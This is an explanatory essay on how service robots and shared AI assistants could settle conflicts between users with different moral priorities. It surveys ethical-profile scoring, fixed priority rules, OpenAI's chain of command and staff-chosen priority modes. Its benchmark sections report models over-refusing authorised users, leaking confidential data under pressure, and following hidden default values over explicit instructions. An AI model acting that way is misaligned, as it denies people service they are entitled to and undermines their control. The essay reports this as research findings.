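# How a machine should arbitrate between users whose ethical preferences conflict

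## What the machine has to decide

Service robots and software assistants often work for more than one person at a time. A guide robot in a shopping mall or a chat assistant in a company's group channel takes requests from whoever has access to it, and eventually two requests will conflict. The machine can then help only one person, or must help one before the other. Engineers have mostly treated this as a scheduling problem, where the aim is to finish tasks safely and waste little time. Newer research also treats it as a moral problem. People disagree about who deserves help first, and a machine that works for all of them needs some way to choose.

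*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that contains most of the problem. A robot in a mall is guiding Alice to a bathroom. Alice has a small child with her and is in a hurry. Bob, who is elderly, asks the robot to take him to a pharmacy. The robot can guide only one of them, so it must either continue with Alice or leave her to help Bob.

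A machine makes a choice whether it carries on or breaks off. Ng (2026) argues more generally in *Designing for Disagreement* that "urgent cases first", "keep to the queue" and "vulnerable people first" are all reasonable principles that often conflict, and that whichever one a robot follows by default commits it to somebody's values.

### Wants, and views about who goes first

Alice wants the bathroom and Bob wants the pharmacy. Their wants conflict, but this is not yet a moral disagreement, because they may agree completely about which of them should have the robot. Each of them also has a view about who ought to go first, and that view may favour the other person. Bob, for example, may think that a parent with a small child should not have to wait for someone like him, even though he still wants to get to the pharmacy.

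In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist Harsanyi (1955) separated a person's "subjective" preferences from their "ethical" ones, which express only their unbiased and impersonal attitudes. Someone can morally disapprove of an unequal distribution of income that benefits them and still prefer it, and even fight for it, which Harsanyi considered regrettable but not illogical. On this account, judging impersonally means judging as if one had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's circumstances and tastes in place of one's own.

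The robot researchers ask for something weaker. In the system of Reichert and colleagues, a user's moral preferences apply to everybody alike. If Bob thinks elderly people should go first, his preference counts in favor of any elderly person, without favoring Bob himself. An elderly user could still have chosen that principle because it benefits him.

Some people think views of this kind should not count at all. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a fair allocation of goods should respect people's preferences about what they get themselves and ignore their preferences about what others get, because otherwise some people count twice. In an example from BLTC Research's guide to utilitarianism, my wish to be rich and your wish to be rich both belong in the calculation, but my wish that you be poor does not. In the mall, the robot would count Alice's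 and Bob's wishes for a guide and ignore what each thinks the other deserves. Unless one wish were plainly stronger, it would have little basis for choosing between them. In the robot papers, by contrast, users' views about who should take precedence are meant to settle the conflict between their wants.

### Profiles, grades and scores

A machine can only use such views if it has them in a form it can read. An ethical profile is a machine-readable record of how much weight a person gives to various moral considerations in a given setting. Each entry in it is a disposition, such as "give precedence to elderly people", and the user gives each disposition a grade from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most weight. (Reichert and colleagues say "rank", which is a little confusing, since rank 5 is the top.) Users fill in their profiles through an app when they register, or start from default values that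 the system adjusts over time, or let it learn the grades from their feedback. These are the grades in the example:

| Give precedence to | Alice's grade | Bob's grade |
|---|---|---|
| people with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| people in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| people with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| people with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

Facts such as Alice having a child or Bob being old are recorded separately from the table, as conditions. A condition is a true-or-false statement about a user that bears on their claim. Two are true of Alice (small child, urgency) and one of Bob (elderly). Users declare some conditions themselves, and the robot leaves out any they choose to withhold. It infers others from its sensors or from background data.

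Context, such as the place and the time, is the other input, and it can change the grades. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot-to-robot negotiation system on which the mall robot builds. The Alice in that paper, an athlete with an injured leg, gives injured people a 3 at the airport and a 4 in a hospital. She gives people travelling with a pet a 2 at the airport and no grade in the hospital, where the question does not come up.

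The robot computes a score for each claim from these parts. If g(c) is the grade that a profile attaches to condition c, that profile's score for a claim is the sum of g(c) over every condition that is true of the claimant. (Reichert and colleagues call this sum the "ethical impact". In RobEthiChor, a grade can also be subtracted, when a task works against the disposition in question.) By Alice's grades, Alice's claim scores 4 + 3 = 7 and Bob's scores 2. By Bob's grades, Alice's claim scores 5 + 3 = 8 and Bob's scores 4. Alice's claim scores higher under both profiles, including Bob's own, so the robot carries on to the bathroom.

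So the leading example of a moral conflict between users isn't one, because the users want different things but their moral views agree. A small change to the facts produces a real disagreement. Suppose Alice is in a hurry but has no child with her. Her grades put her ahead of Bob 3 to 2, and his put him ahead of her 4 to 3, so each profile favours its owner. If the conditions are swapped, so that Alice is elderly and Bob is in a hurry, Alice's grades favour Bob 3 to 2 and Bob's favour Alice 4 to 3. Each would let the other go first, so they still disagree and the robot still has no decision.

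It can also happen that one user should give way by their own grades, while the other should not. Memon and colleagues designed their airport scenario this way. Alice and Bob, each with an assistive robot, both need an elevator that holds one wheelchair. Bob is elderly and his flight is about to leave. In her grades for the airport, Alice gives her own injury a 3 and Bob's age and emergency a total of 2 + 5 = 7, so her robot gives way.

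Adding Alice's scores assumes that their sizes matter as well as their order. Reichert and colleagues formally define a profile as an ordering of dispositions, which would show only that Alice puts small children above old age and above disability, not how she ranks someone who is both elderly and disabled. Adding the scores gives that person 2 + 2 = 4, an exact tie with a small child, but it is doubtful that someone who types a 4 into an app means anything so precise.

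### What the law leaves open

Users' grades do not govern everything a robot does, and robotics researchers describe the limit using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's terms "hard ethics" and "soft ethics". *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018) defines hard ethics as the moral argument that makes or changes the law, such as the argument that helped to dismantle apartheid in South Africa. Soft ethics covers what one ought to do beyond complying with the law.

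The robot researchers kept the terms "hard ethics" and "soft ethics" but changed their meanings. In their usage, hard ethics is the law, regulation and safety rules that no user's preference may override, and soft ethics is the set of moral choices left open once the machine has satisfied those rules. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes hard ethics as an envelope around everything the machine may do. It gives the example of a drone that monitors the environment and must follow aviation rules, which are hard ethics. How far the drone should disturb wildlife, or intrude on people living nearby, to collect better data is a matter of soft ethics, and stakeholders can legitimately disagree about it.

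Under the new meanings, a robot cannot use hard ethics to condemn a law, as Floridi's version allows, because its hard ethics is the law. The approach therefore depends on the law being decent. Floridi saw this and thought soft ethics appropriate only where regulation is already on the right side of morality, which in his view meant mainly the European Union.

For the mall robot, the boundary matters mostly in emergencies. If Bob's request fell under the emergency rules, the robot's built-in behaviour would take over and it would not use anyone's grades. Alice's hurry is an ordinary condition, worth 3 points in either profile.

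Reichert and colleagues also tie their default rule to hard ethics. The machine applies this rule, first come, first served, when no agreement emerges. The connection to hard ethics looks weak, because a mall robot does not break the law by leaving the queue, and Ng lists keeping to the queue among the principles open to reasonable disagreement.

Inside the envelope, moral preferences are harder to engineer for than ordinary requirements. A vague ordinary requirement may just be unfinished, but Autili and colleagues point out that an ethical one can be fully explicit and still have no single correct reading. For example, "Give precedence to people in urgency" leaves open whether a toddler who needs a bathroom counts.

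### Inside and outside the machine

Memon and colleagues give several reasons why Alice and Bob might not talk it over: they may not share a language, may be shy, may want to keep their circumstances private, or may be sitting in different vehicles. Staff could decide, if any are nearby. Reichert and colleagues want the robot to manage without either, and include "without external coordination" in their research question.

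Their method, which they call self-negotiation, is internal negotiation because one machine makes and judges offers for each user in turn, using the users' profiles. External coordination relies on anything outside the machine, whether another machine, a central scheduler, a member of staff or the users themselves. RobEthiChor uses nearly the same profiles and scores, but it is external because each user has a separate robot and the two robots must exchange messages. The stakes also differ. The airport robots settle who takes the elevator first and both passengers keep their robots, whereas the mall robot settles whose errand it will pursue at all and the other person is left without a guide.

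The distinction between internal and external coordination applies only to the moment of decision. Users supplied their profiles earlier, and the robot may scan a boarding pass to confirm that a flight is about to leave. Reichert and colleagues do not treat such checks as external coordination, which seems fair, since nobody outside takes part in the choice. An "internal" decision can therefore depend heavily on outside information.

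Keeping the decision inside one robot means that Bob never learns the facts about Alice. The drawback for privacy is that the robot has to hold both users' complete data at once, whereas each airport robot holds only its own passenger's data and whatever the other side chooses to disclose. Reichert and colleagues keep the two users' data separate within the robot and delete each set when the robot no longer needs it.

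### Other settings, and five views

The same kind of conflict also occurs where there is no queue. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed people in a nursing home about a robot that would escort residents to and from therapy. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, while a caregiver said that "safety comes first" for those who cannot judge the danger. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies chat assistants shared by a whole team. In one case, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, and an engineer asks the assistant to continue it.

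Without an explicit rule, a language model has no settled way of handling the second case. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training that assumes a single user with a single objective, and they warn that the model may side with whoever words a request most assertively. Nearly all of the 26 models they tested followed instructions less accurately when the users' instructions conflicted. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%.

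Some of the people a machine affects do not operate it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies of assistants built around one user, calls them "non-users". Alice's child is a non-user who has no profile, so the robot considers the child only as a condition in Alice's profile.

There are five main views on how the machine should choose. The simplest is that it should apply fixed priority rules, which designers or operators write in advance, regardless of what Alice and Bob think. The second gives the decision to people outside the machine. Ng, for example, proposes that station staff pick a priority mode from an approved menu and that anyone the robot makes wait can contest the result. On the third view, the machine combines the users' scores by a formula; plain addition would give Alice's claim 15 and Bob's 6.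 On the fourth, which Reichert and colleagues defend, the machine negotiates between the profiles, making an offer for one user and testing it against the other's grades until one side accepts or the offers run out. On the fifth, the machine should weigh the reasons behind each user's preference instead of the grades, and determine which reasons hold up against the other user's.

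## First view: fixed priority rules set in advance

The simplest way to settle a conflict between Alice and Bob is to decide it before either of them arrives. The mall's operator could adopt a familiar rule, that the robot serves whoever asked first, and print it on the robot's side. Alice then knows before she sets off that the robot will not abandon her halfway to the bathroom. If Bob suspects that the robot broke the rule, somebody can compare two timestamps. Neither of them can gain priority by exaggerating, because only the order of requests matters, whereas with profiles Bob could raise his own grade for elderly people from 4 to 5. The robot also doesn't need to know that Bob is old or that Alice is in a hurry.

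OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's language models should behave, gives predictability as a reason for writing down default rules. A model could in theory derive many of these rules from general principles, but OpenAI considers this impractical on the fly, and it would make the model's behavior harder for people to predict.

Most of these advantages come from having a public rule at all, so even a fairly poor rule would still provide most of them. Designers therefore don't have to find the correct moral theory first, but the advantages also give them little guidance on which rule to choose.

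### Queue, urgency, rank and lexical order

Under queue order, the robot helps people in the order they asked. Alice asked first, so the robot continues to the bathroom and Bob waits, regardless of anything else about them. A robot that applies this rule strictly never interrupts a task for a new request.

Under an urgency-first rule, the robot helps the person with the more pressing need. Alice is in a hurry and Bob, as far as the robot knows, is not, so again it carries on. But whoever writes the rule must define urgency, and Bob may be going to the pharmacy for a medicine he should have taken an hour ago. The rule is also much easier to game than a queue, since anyone can claim to be in a hurry.

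Both rules give an answer in the two variants of the example in which the users' grades give none:

| Facts (Alice always asked first) | Queue order | Urgency first | Users' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has a child and is in a hurry; Bob is elderly | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Alice is in a hurry; Bob is elderly | Alice | Alice | no decision, each profile favours its owner |
| Alice is elderly; Bob is in a hurry | Alice | Bob | no decision, each profile favours the other user |

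The two rules part in the last row, and nothing in either rule shows which of them is better.

A rule of rank or authority puts the more senior person's instructions first. It can't settle a conflict between two shoppers, who have no rank in a mall, though it could give priority to a security guard who needed the robot. It suits workplaces better because people there already have ranks, as when a chief executive and an engineer send an assistant opposite orders. Unlike a queue, the rule takes account of who is asking, but it ignores the merit of the request.

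Lexical order ranks several rules and applies a lower one only when the higher ones tie. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by first letter and use the second only to break ties. A mall could adopt "medical needs, then urgency, then the queue". If Alice and Bob are both in a hurry and neither has a medical need, the robot follows the queue and stays with Alice. If only Bob has a medical need, he goes first, however rushed Alice is or however long she has waited. Under lexical order, lower-ranked claims can never combine to outweigh a higher-ranked one, as they can when a machine adds up scores.

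This makes the scale of measurement important. If the robot estimated urgency to the minute, two people would almost never tie, so their places in the queue would almost never matter, even though the queue is part of the rule. A designer who wants the lower rules to affect decisions has to keep the higher categories coarse.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's published rules for its models, which it calls the chain of command, form a lexical order ranked by authority. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the model uses these levels to resolve conflicts.

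The October 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks instructions in five levels, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI but can vary between products. Developers are the businesses that build applications on the model, and users are the people who use those applications. Guidelines are weak defaults that even the context of a request can override. The model collects every instruction that might apply and gives each one the level of its source. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. Text that a user quotes or a tool returns has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

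OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the latest version, of October 29, 2026, as built around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI still sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within the bounds set by OpenAI and the developers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". A later instruction still overrides an earlier one at the same level.

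This last rule makes sense for a single user, because people change their minds. Someone who has told the model not to let them order sweets can later order a lava cake by explicitly taking back the ban. The rule has an odd result for two users, because the hierarchy has only one level for users. Messages from the chief executive and the engineer in the same conversation therefore have equal authority. If the chief executive orders a halt and the engineer then asks the model to continue, the model should continue under a literal reading of the rule, because the engineer's message came later.

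A company can avoid this by ranking its staff in a developer instruction, which outranks anything users write. The model then has a proper rule for dealing with several people, but the rule works only if the model follows it, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. Other developers rely less on rules. For example, thezvi points out that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec emphasises principles and rules of action.

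### How well models follow a ranking

Muses-Bench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, tests whether language models can follow fixed rules about several users. It starts from a general formula. Among the permitted actions, the model should choose the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

Here Uᵢ(a) measures how well action a serves user i, given that user's authority and private information, and wᵢ is a nonnegative priority weight that someone outside the model sets. The model may not consider actions that satisfy a lower-ranked user at the expense of a conflicting request from a higher-ranked one, or actions that reveal private information without permission.

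The formula could represent many ways of weighing people against each other, but the benchmark uses only three of them, and the researchers fixed the weights and constraints for each in advance.

In the instruction-following test, 2 to 10 simulated colleagues send instructions at once, each with an authority level from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for an executive. The model should follow every instruction it can, and obey the higher-ranked person where instructions conflict. Yang and colleagues score this in two ways. The selection score, measured on 304 scenarios, is twice the number of instructions the model rightly accepted, divided by the sum of the number it accepted and the number it should have accepted. For example, if two instructions are valid and the model accepts both plus an invalid one, it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. Execution accuracy, measured on another 1,298 scenarios,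 is the share of checkable demands, such as keeping a report under 100 words, that the output meets.

In the access-control test, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database. It should answer the people on a list, such as the HR director, and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score reflects how well it keeps information from unauthorised people, and the utility score is the share of authorised people who get what they asked for. In the third test, the model schedules a meeting. It weights everyone's wishes equally and treats the availability of the required attendees as a hard constraint. The access-control and scheduling tests have 216 scenarios each.

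Of the 26 models, 16 are proprietary and 10 have weights anyone can download. Their average scores run from 41.8 out of 100 for Llama-3-8B, an old, small model, to 90.5 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at selecting instructions, with 97.3, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both at 96.9. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, but GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4.

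In access control, several models kept secrets largely by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on utility. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.1 on utility but leaked more, and its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. Scheduling was the hardest test, and even GLM-5.3 found a valid time in only 80.1% of cases.

Some models lost much more execution accuracy than others when the users disagreed. GLM-5.3 fell only from 94.2 to 91.2, but Qwen3.5-397B fell from 92.4 to 82.0 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86 to 62. Yang and colleagues attribute these losses to the conflict, but their own control experiments only partly support them. For four models, they reran the conflict scenarios with each top-ranked user's request on its own, so that nobody was left to disagree:

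| Model | Users agree | Users conflict | Top-ranked request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 |

Removing the conflict brought scores back up for Qwen3-30B and, to some extent, GPT-4o mini, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2. This suggests that conflict wasn't the whole problem for the last two. The requests in the conflict scenarios were probably harder to carry out even without the conflict, or removing the other users also removed useful context.

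Another control is more worrying for anyone who wants to govern a language model with a written ranking. The researchers gave the most junior job title the highest authority and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task, not on job title. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70.3 to 63.6, so it seems to have relied partly on an assumption that senior people prevail. Writing the rule out in more detail, with a verified list of everyone's rank and an explicit procedure for conflicts, did not reliably help. It raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8.

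These are problems with language models that read a rule as text. Ordinary software that compares two arrival times does not have them, which is a good reason to put the rule in ordinary software where possible. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend authorisation checks outside the model for confidential data.

Muses-Bench measures only whether a model obeys a given rule. A model would get full marks for halting development on the chief executive's order even if the order were a serious mistake and the engineer were right to continue. So a high score is no evidence that the ranking is fair or wise. Yang and colleagues call their hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They think that in real use, authority should come from explicit policies on matters such as ownership, delegation and consent, and they warn that ranking people by seniority alone may reinforce existing inequalities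 of power.

### The priorities a model already has

A machine with no priority rule still favors some values over others. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested which values models put first in a home when nobody has told them which to prefer. Their benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 computer-generated household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that serve different values. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could comfort the woman or mop the floor for safety.

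The researchers used language models to write the scenarios and how each person in the scene might react to each action, then drew the value labels from these simulated reactions. They tested 10 vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) that roboticists use for planning. To find each model's defaults, they counted each choice as a win for the value behind the chosen action over the values behind the other actions. Across the models, safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines) tended to win, while privacy and the protection of sensitive information tended to lose.

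The obvious way for a household that cares most about privacy to change this is to tell the robot. Han and colleagues told each model which value to put first. When the instruction matched the model's default, it picked a correct action 65% to 80% of the time. When the instruction went against the default, it was right only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time, compared with about 20% for picking at random. Failure to understand the actions explains only part of this. Even when a model could correctly identify which value an action served, its accuracy was between 15.9% and 29.3%.

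Most of these models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the largest models. Training also seems able to fix the problem. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the weaker models, on part of their data, its accuracy on instructions that went against its defaults rose from 18% to 78%. Still, before this training, the models in effect had an unpublished priority rule that a plain instruction could hardly change. This strengthens the case for fixed rules, because the realistic alternative to a public rule may be a hidden one. It also means that writing a rule into a prompt may not be enough to make a model follow it.

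### When moral expectations change

A designer who builds in a priority scheme or a single ethical theory assumes that people's moral expectations are stable, similar from person to person, and foreseeable before the machine is used. Autili and colleagues raise the main objection to fixed rules, which is that these assumptions are false. Expectations differ between individuals and cultures, depend on the situation, and shift as norms and laws change.

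Their environmental drone example shows how a fixed rule can go wrong. How much the drone may disturb wildlife depends on the season, the place and current conservation priorities, and people near a residential area may expect more privacy than visitors to a nature reserve. Some conflicts appear only after the design stage, when circumstances change, for instance when a community holds a new event under the flight path. A designer who fixed the balance between good data, privacy and wildlife in advance would sometimes get it wrong, even if everyone had accepted that balance at launch.

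Autili and colleagues conclude that designers should specify less about the machine's preferences and more about how it learns them. The designer would set out how the machine gathers and updates people's preferences, detects conflicts and stays within the law, and leave the preferences themselves to be filled in later. They call such specifications "ethical meta-requirements" and want them to complement regulation and ethical analysis at the design stage.

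The objection applies to rules that ignore context, but a fixed rule can include context. "Keep twice the distance in nesting season" accounts for the seasons, though it can't account for a change that nobody foresaw. A meta-requirement is also a fixed rule, since somebody decided before launch whose preferences the machine gathers and how it combines them. The disagreement is therefore about how much to settle in advance. No experiment has resolved it yet, because Autili and colleagues offer a research agenda and have not built a system to compare with a rule-based one.

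Defenders of fixed rules can also reply that rules set in advance need not be permanent or written by engineers alone. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to agree on rules with the people those rules affect. Its example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. Engineers first ask patients, doctors, lawyers and others what the system should do and which values it should protect. They record the answers as goals, and software translates the goals into rules in near-ordinary language, such as "when this happens, then do that, unless …". A second tool checks the rules for conflicts before anyone uses the system.

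Some of these are moral conflicts that people could easily miss. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver if a high-risk patient asks it to stop monitoring. Another forbids the notification if the patient has asked for privacy and not agreed to it. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and they conflict only when both conditions hold. In the case study, the tool also found that a patient could switch from full to partial monitoring while the system was still tracking vital signs outdoors. The new consent ruled out the tracking but the monitoring goal required it, so the controller would have been stuck.

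The tool shows people where two rules conflict, but the stakeholders still have to decide which rule takes priority. Silva Junior and colleagues want them to record their reasons so that others can reopen the decision later. The researchers also accept that people may have to settle some conflicts while the system is running, which concedes part of Autili and colleagues' point. The method works best when the stakeholders are few and easy to find. A hospital can consult its patients and doctors, but a mall can at best consult people who resemble Alice and Bob.

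Rules can also change after launch. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions of the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, before a larger rewrite in October 2026. The September 2025 revision put the root level above the system level, which had previously had equal authority, and included some changes based on public input. The October 2026 rewrite moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level, where nobody could override it, to the user level. The blogger thezvi regretted the change, and could identify it because both versions are public. People affected by a fixed rule can see what they are objecting to, although OpenAI still decides whether to act on their objections.

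Revising the rules every few months can keep up with public opinion or a new law. It is too slow for a mall that is quiet on Tuesday morning and packed on Saturday afternoon, unless the designers foresaw the difference or staff on site are allowed to switch between approved rules. No revision will make one rule match both Alice's and Bob's moral views when they disagree. A defender of fixed rules can accept this, because a public rule is useful precisely when people disagree. For example, someone who thinks parents with small children should go first still waits their turn at the bakery, and usually doesn't feel wronged.

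## Second view: a decision by someone outside the machine

A fixed rule still leaves the mall with one robot and two people who want it. A supervisor in the control room may have better options. She might see that another robot is idle near the pharmacy, or she could ask a guard to walk Bob there. If neither is possible, she can at least decide with the authority the mall has given her. The robot has information about only the two requests, and shoppers have little reason to accept its ranking of who matters more.

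Even Reichert and colleagues, who want the robot to decide alone, accept that a robot in a fleet could call another robot for the person it turned down, and that some services need a human worker.

### A central scheduler

The Open Source Robotics Foundation publishes RMF, a software framework for coordinating robots from different makers in one building. The foundation's *Tasks in RMF* describes how the framework assigns work. A request goes to a program called the dispatcher, which notifies the software that manages each fleet. If a fleet can do the job, its software works out how to fit it in and replies with a bid stating the cost. The dispatcher compares the bids and awards the task to one fleet. In the mall, Bob's request would go to the dispatcher instead of to Alice's robot. The idle robot near the pharmacy could take him and Alice would keep hers, so nobody would have to choose between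 Alice and Bob.

The scheduler helps less when every robot is busy. RMF's dispatcher can choose the bid with the earliest finish or the lowest cost. *RobotFleet* (2025) describes another central planner, which can spread tasks to minimize the busiest robot's workload. None of these criteria measures whether Alice or Bob has the stronger claim. A delivery request in OSRF's demonstration software can include a priority value, but whoever submits the request has to set it. A scheduler therefore avoids many conflicts by finding spare capacity, but it needs a rule from elsewhere to settle the rest.

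With enough robots, there may be few conflicts left to decide. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (Garces, Castro and colleagues, 2026) simulates nine robots serving real nursing requests from a Boston hospital. The planner tests each possible assignment against 20 simulated futures. In the busiest weeks, it cut typical average waits by about 5% compared with other methods, and the longest waits by more. A plain queue, one of those other methods, also served all 36,948 requests in those weeks, because the researchers had first worked out how many robots the wards needed. Having enough robots seems to have mattered more than clever scheduling. The study measured waiting times but didn't assess whether the right requests were made to wait.

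Extra robots also create work. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulates deliveries based on 33,079 transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg. The controller assigns each request to a human porter or a robot after checking deadlines, staff and elevators. Adding two robots raised the share of late or unfinished requests by 0.37 percentage points, and by 0.82 points for urgent ones. Staff spent 56.4 minutes per 100 beds per day supporting the robots, including loading and cleaning them. In one scenario without robots, doubling the elevator capacity cut late deliveries from 55% to 3%. The researchers had to assume the staffing and deadlines, so these figures may not match any real hospital. But a second robot for Bob may well have to wait for the same elevator as the first.

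### Asking a member of staff

A machine can also ask a person to decide. The robot notices that Bob's request conflicts with Alice's, sends the facts to someone on duty, carries on with Alice while it waits, and then follows the answer. It needs a default in case no answer comes. A supervisor who replies after thirty seconds is much slower than the robot of Reichert and colleagues, which decides in 1 to 1.5 seconds, but the difference hardly matters if the bathroom is three minutes away.

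Many US states recommended a similar arrangement for a far more serious choice, how to ration ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* reviewed 26 state guidelines, 15 of which recommended that a committee independent of patient care make the decision, to keep it objective, avoid conflicts of commitment, and spare bedside clinicians moral distress. Twenty-two discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, which has the same structure as leaving Alice halfway to help Bob.

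Only some of these reasons carry over to robots. A guide robot presumably feels no distress, and it has no commitment to Alice unless somebody programs one. Objectivity does carry over, but outsiders aren't automatically objective. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* found that team members in Washington State simulations were reluctant to set aside the individual patient, even though their task was fair allocation across the population. *Ethical dilemmas due to the Covid-19 pandemic* warns that carers may be blamed for a decision they had no part in. The guard standing next to the robot could be blamed in the same way when the control room sends the robot away from Alice.

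A more practical weakness is that staff can answer only so many questions at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but occasionally ask staff for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the slow replies added to the congestion. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 cars stalled and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has.

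Those cars' requests concerned traffic lights rather than whose claim came first, but an airport's staff would face the same kind of surge if a storm delayed forty flights. *HECTOR* (2026), on supervising robot fleets, likewise notes that remote control by humans scales poorly with fleet size. The questions then need a priority rule. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that if agents can do nothing until a person answers them, it is best to answer the question with the greatest weight first. Somebody has to set those weights, so the problem of whom to help first recurs in the queue for the arbiter. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) leaves the case of several robots competing for one operator to future work. Waymo has since set up a system for ranking problems by priority, and is changing its software so that the cars act more decisively in a power cut, which moves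 part of the decision back into the machine.

### Handing the question back to the users

The robot could instead tell Alice and Bob that they both want its help and let them decide. One of them then tells the robot what they agreed, and it uses a default if they can't agree. This would work well in the variant where each profile favours the other user, since two people who each offer to let the other go first usually settle it within seconds. Alice and Bob can also mention things that no profile lists, such as the medicine Bob should have taken an hour ago, or notice that the pharmacy is next to the bathroom.

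A robot may help people to talk. *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Shen, Slovak and Jung, in which a robot called Keepon distracted quarrelling preschool children with a noise and then led them towards a solution. These children resolved conflicts constructively more often than children without the robot, according to *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020). But a person controlled Keepon, so the experiment didn't test whether a robot can tell when to step in.

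Homes are the obvious place for users to settle conflicts directly, and many conflicts arise there. In a survey about internet-connected devices, *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) found that the most common source of tension between household members was several of them wanting the same device at once. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Just Automate It*, studied how 21 Taiwanese families manage their energy use. When everyone wants to control the same device, one mother asked, "who should it listen to?" She answered that the family has to agree first, for example on whether children may decide the temperature in their own rooms. A father in another family took the opposite view, saying, "The best way is no communication." He sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights through the voice assistant, and she thought it was broken.

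Talking doesn't make people equal either. One husband capped the water heater at 42°C to avoid waste. His wife raised it to 50°C in winter, he turned it back down, and she eventually got used to adjusting it herself before every shower. Another woman could change the air-conditioning schedule only through her husband's phone, because he had installed the system. Hong and colleagues suggest that a setting should show whose comfort it serves and who last changed it, and that defaults should expire unless the household confirms them again. That would at least make it harder for one person's preference to pass as the family's decision.

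### A menu of priority modes

Ng's design, "bounded calibration with contestability", combines a rule chosen in advance with a way to reach a human. The operator first draws up a short menu of acceptable priority modes, such as urgency first, queue order or one that takes account of vulnerability, and excludes discriminatory ones. Authorised staff then pick one mode for a particular place and period, with a limit on how often they can switch. When the robot makes someone wait, it tells them which mode it is using. The person can contest the outcome and ask for a member of staff, but this doesn't reopen the general rule.

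Ng's example is a guide robot that can attend to only one person at a time in a busy concourse between a train station and a mall. At the start of a shift, staff set its mode to "urgency first". A tourist asks for directions just as a distressed person reports a lost wallet. The robot helps the distressed person first, telling the tourist that urgent needs take priority and that it will come back next. The tourist can object by speaking, pressing a button or contacting an operator. The robot then gives a brief explanation and can pass the case to staff. If the tourist tries to change the mode, the robot refuses, because only staff may do that. It logs the mode, the wait, the objection and the result for later review.

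Unlike designs based on ethical profiles, this one gives users no settings of their own. Ng argues that full control would expose users to coercion, bring their preferences into conflict, and burden them when they are short of time. People with only a little control over a machine can also take the blame for what it does.

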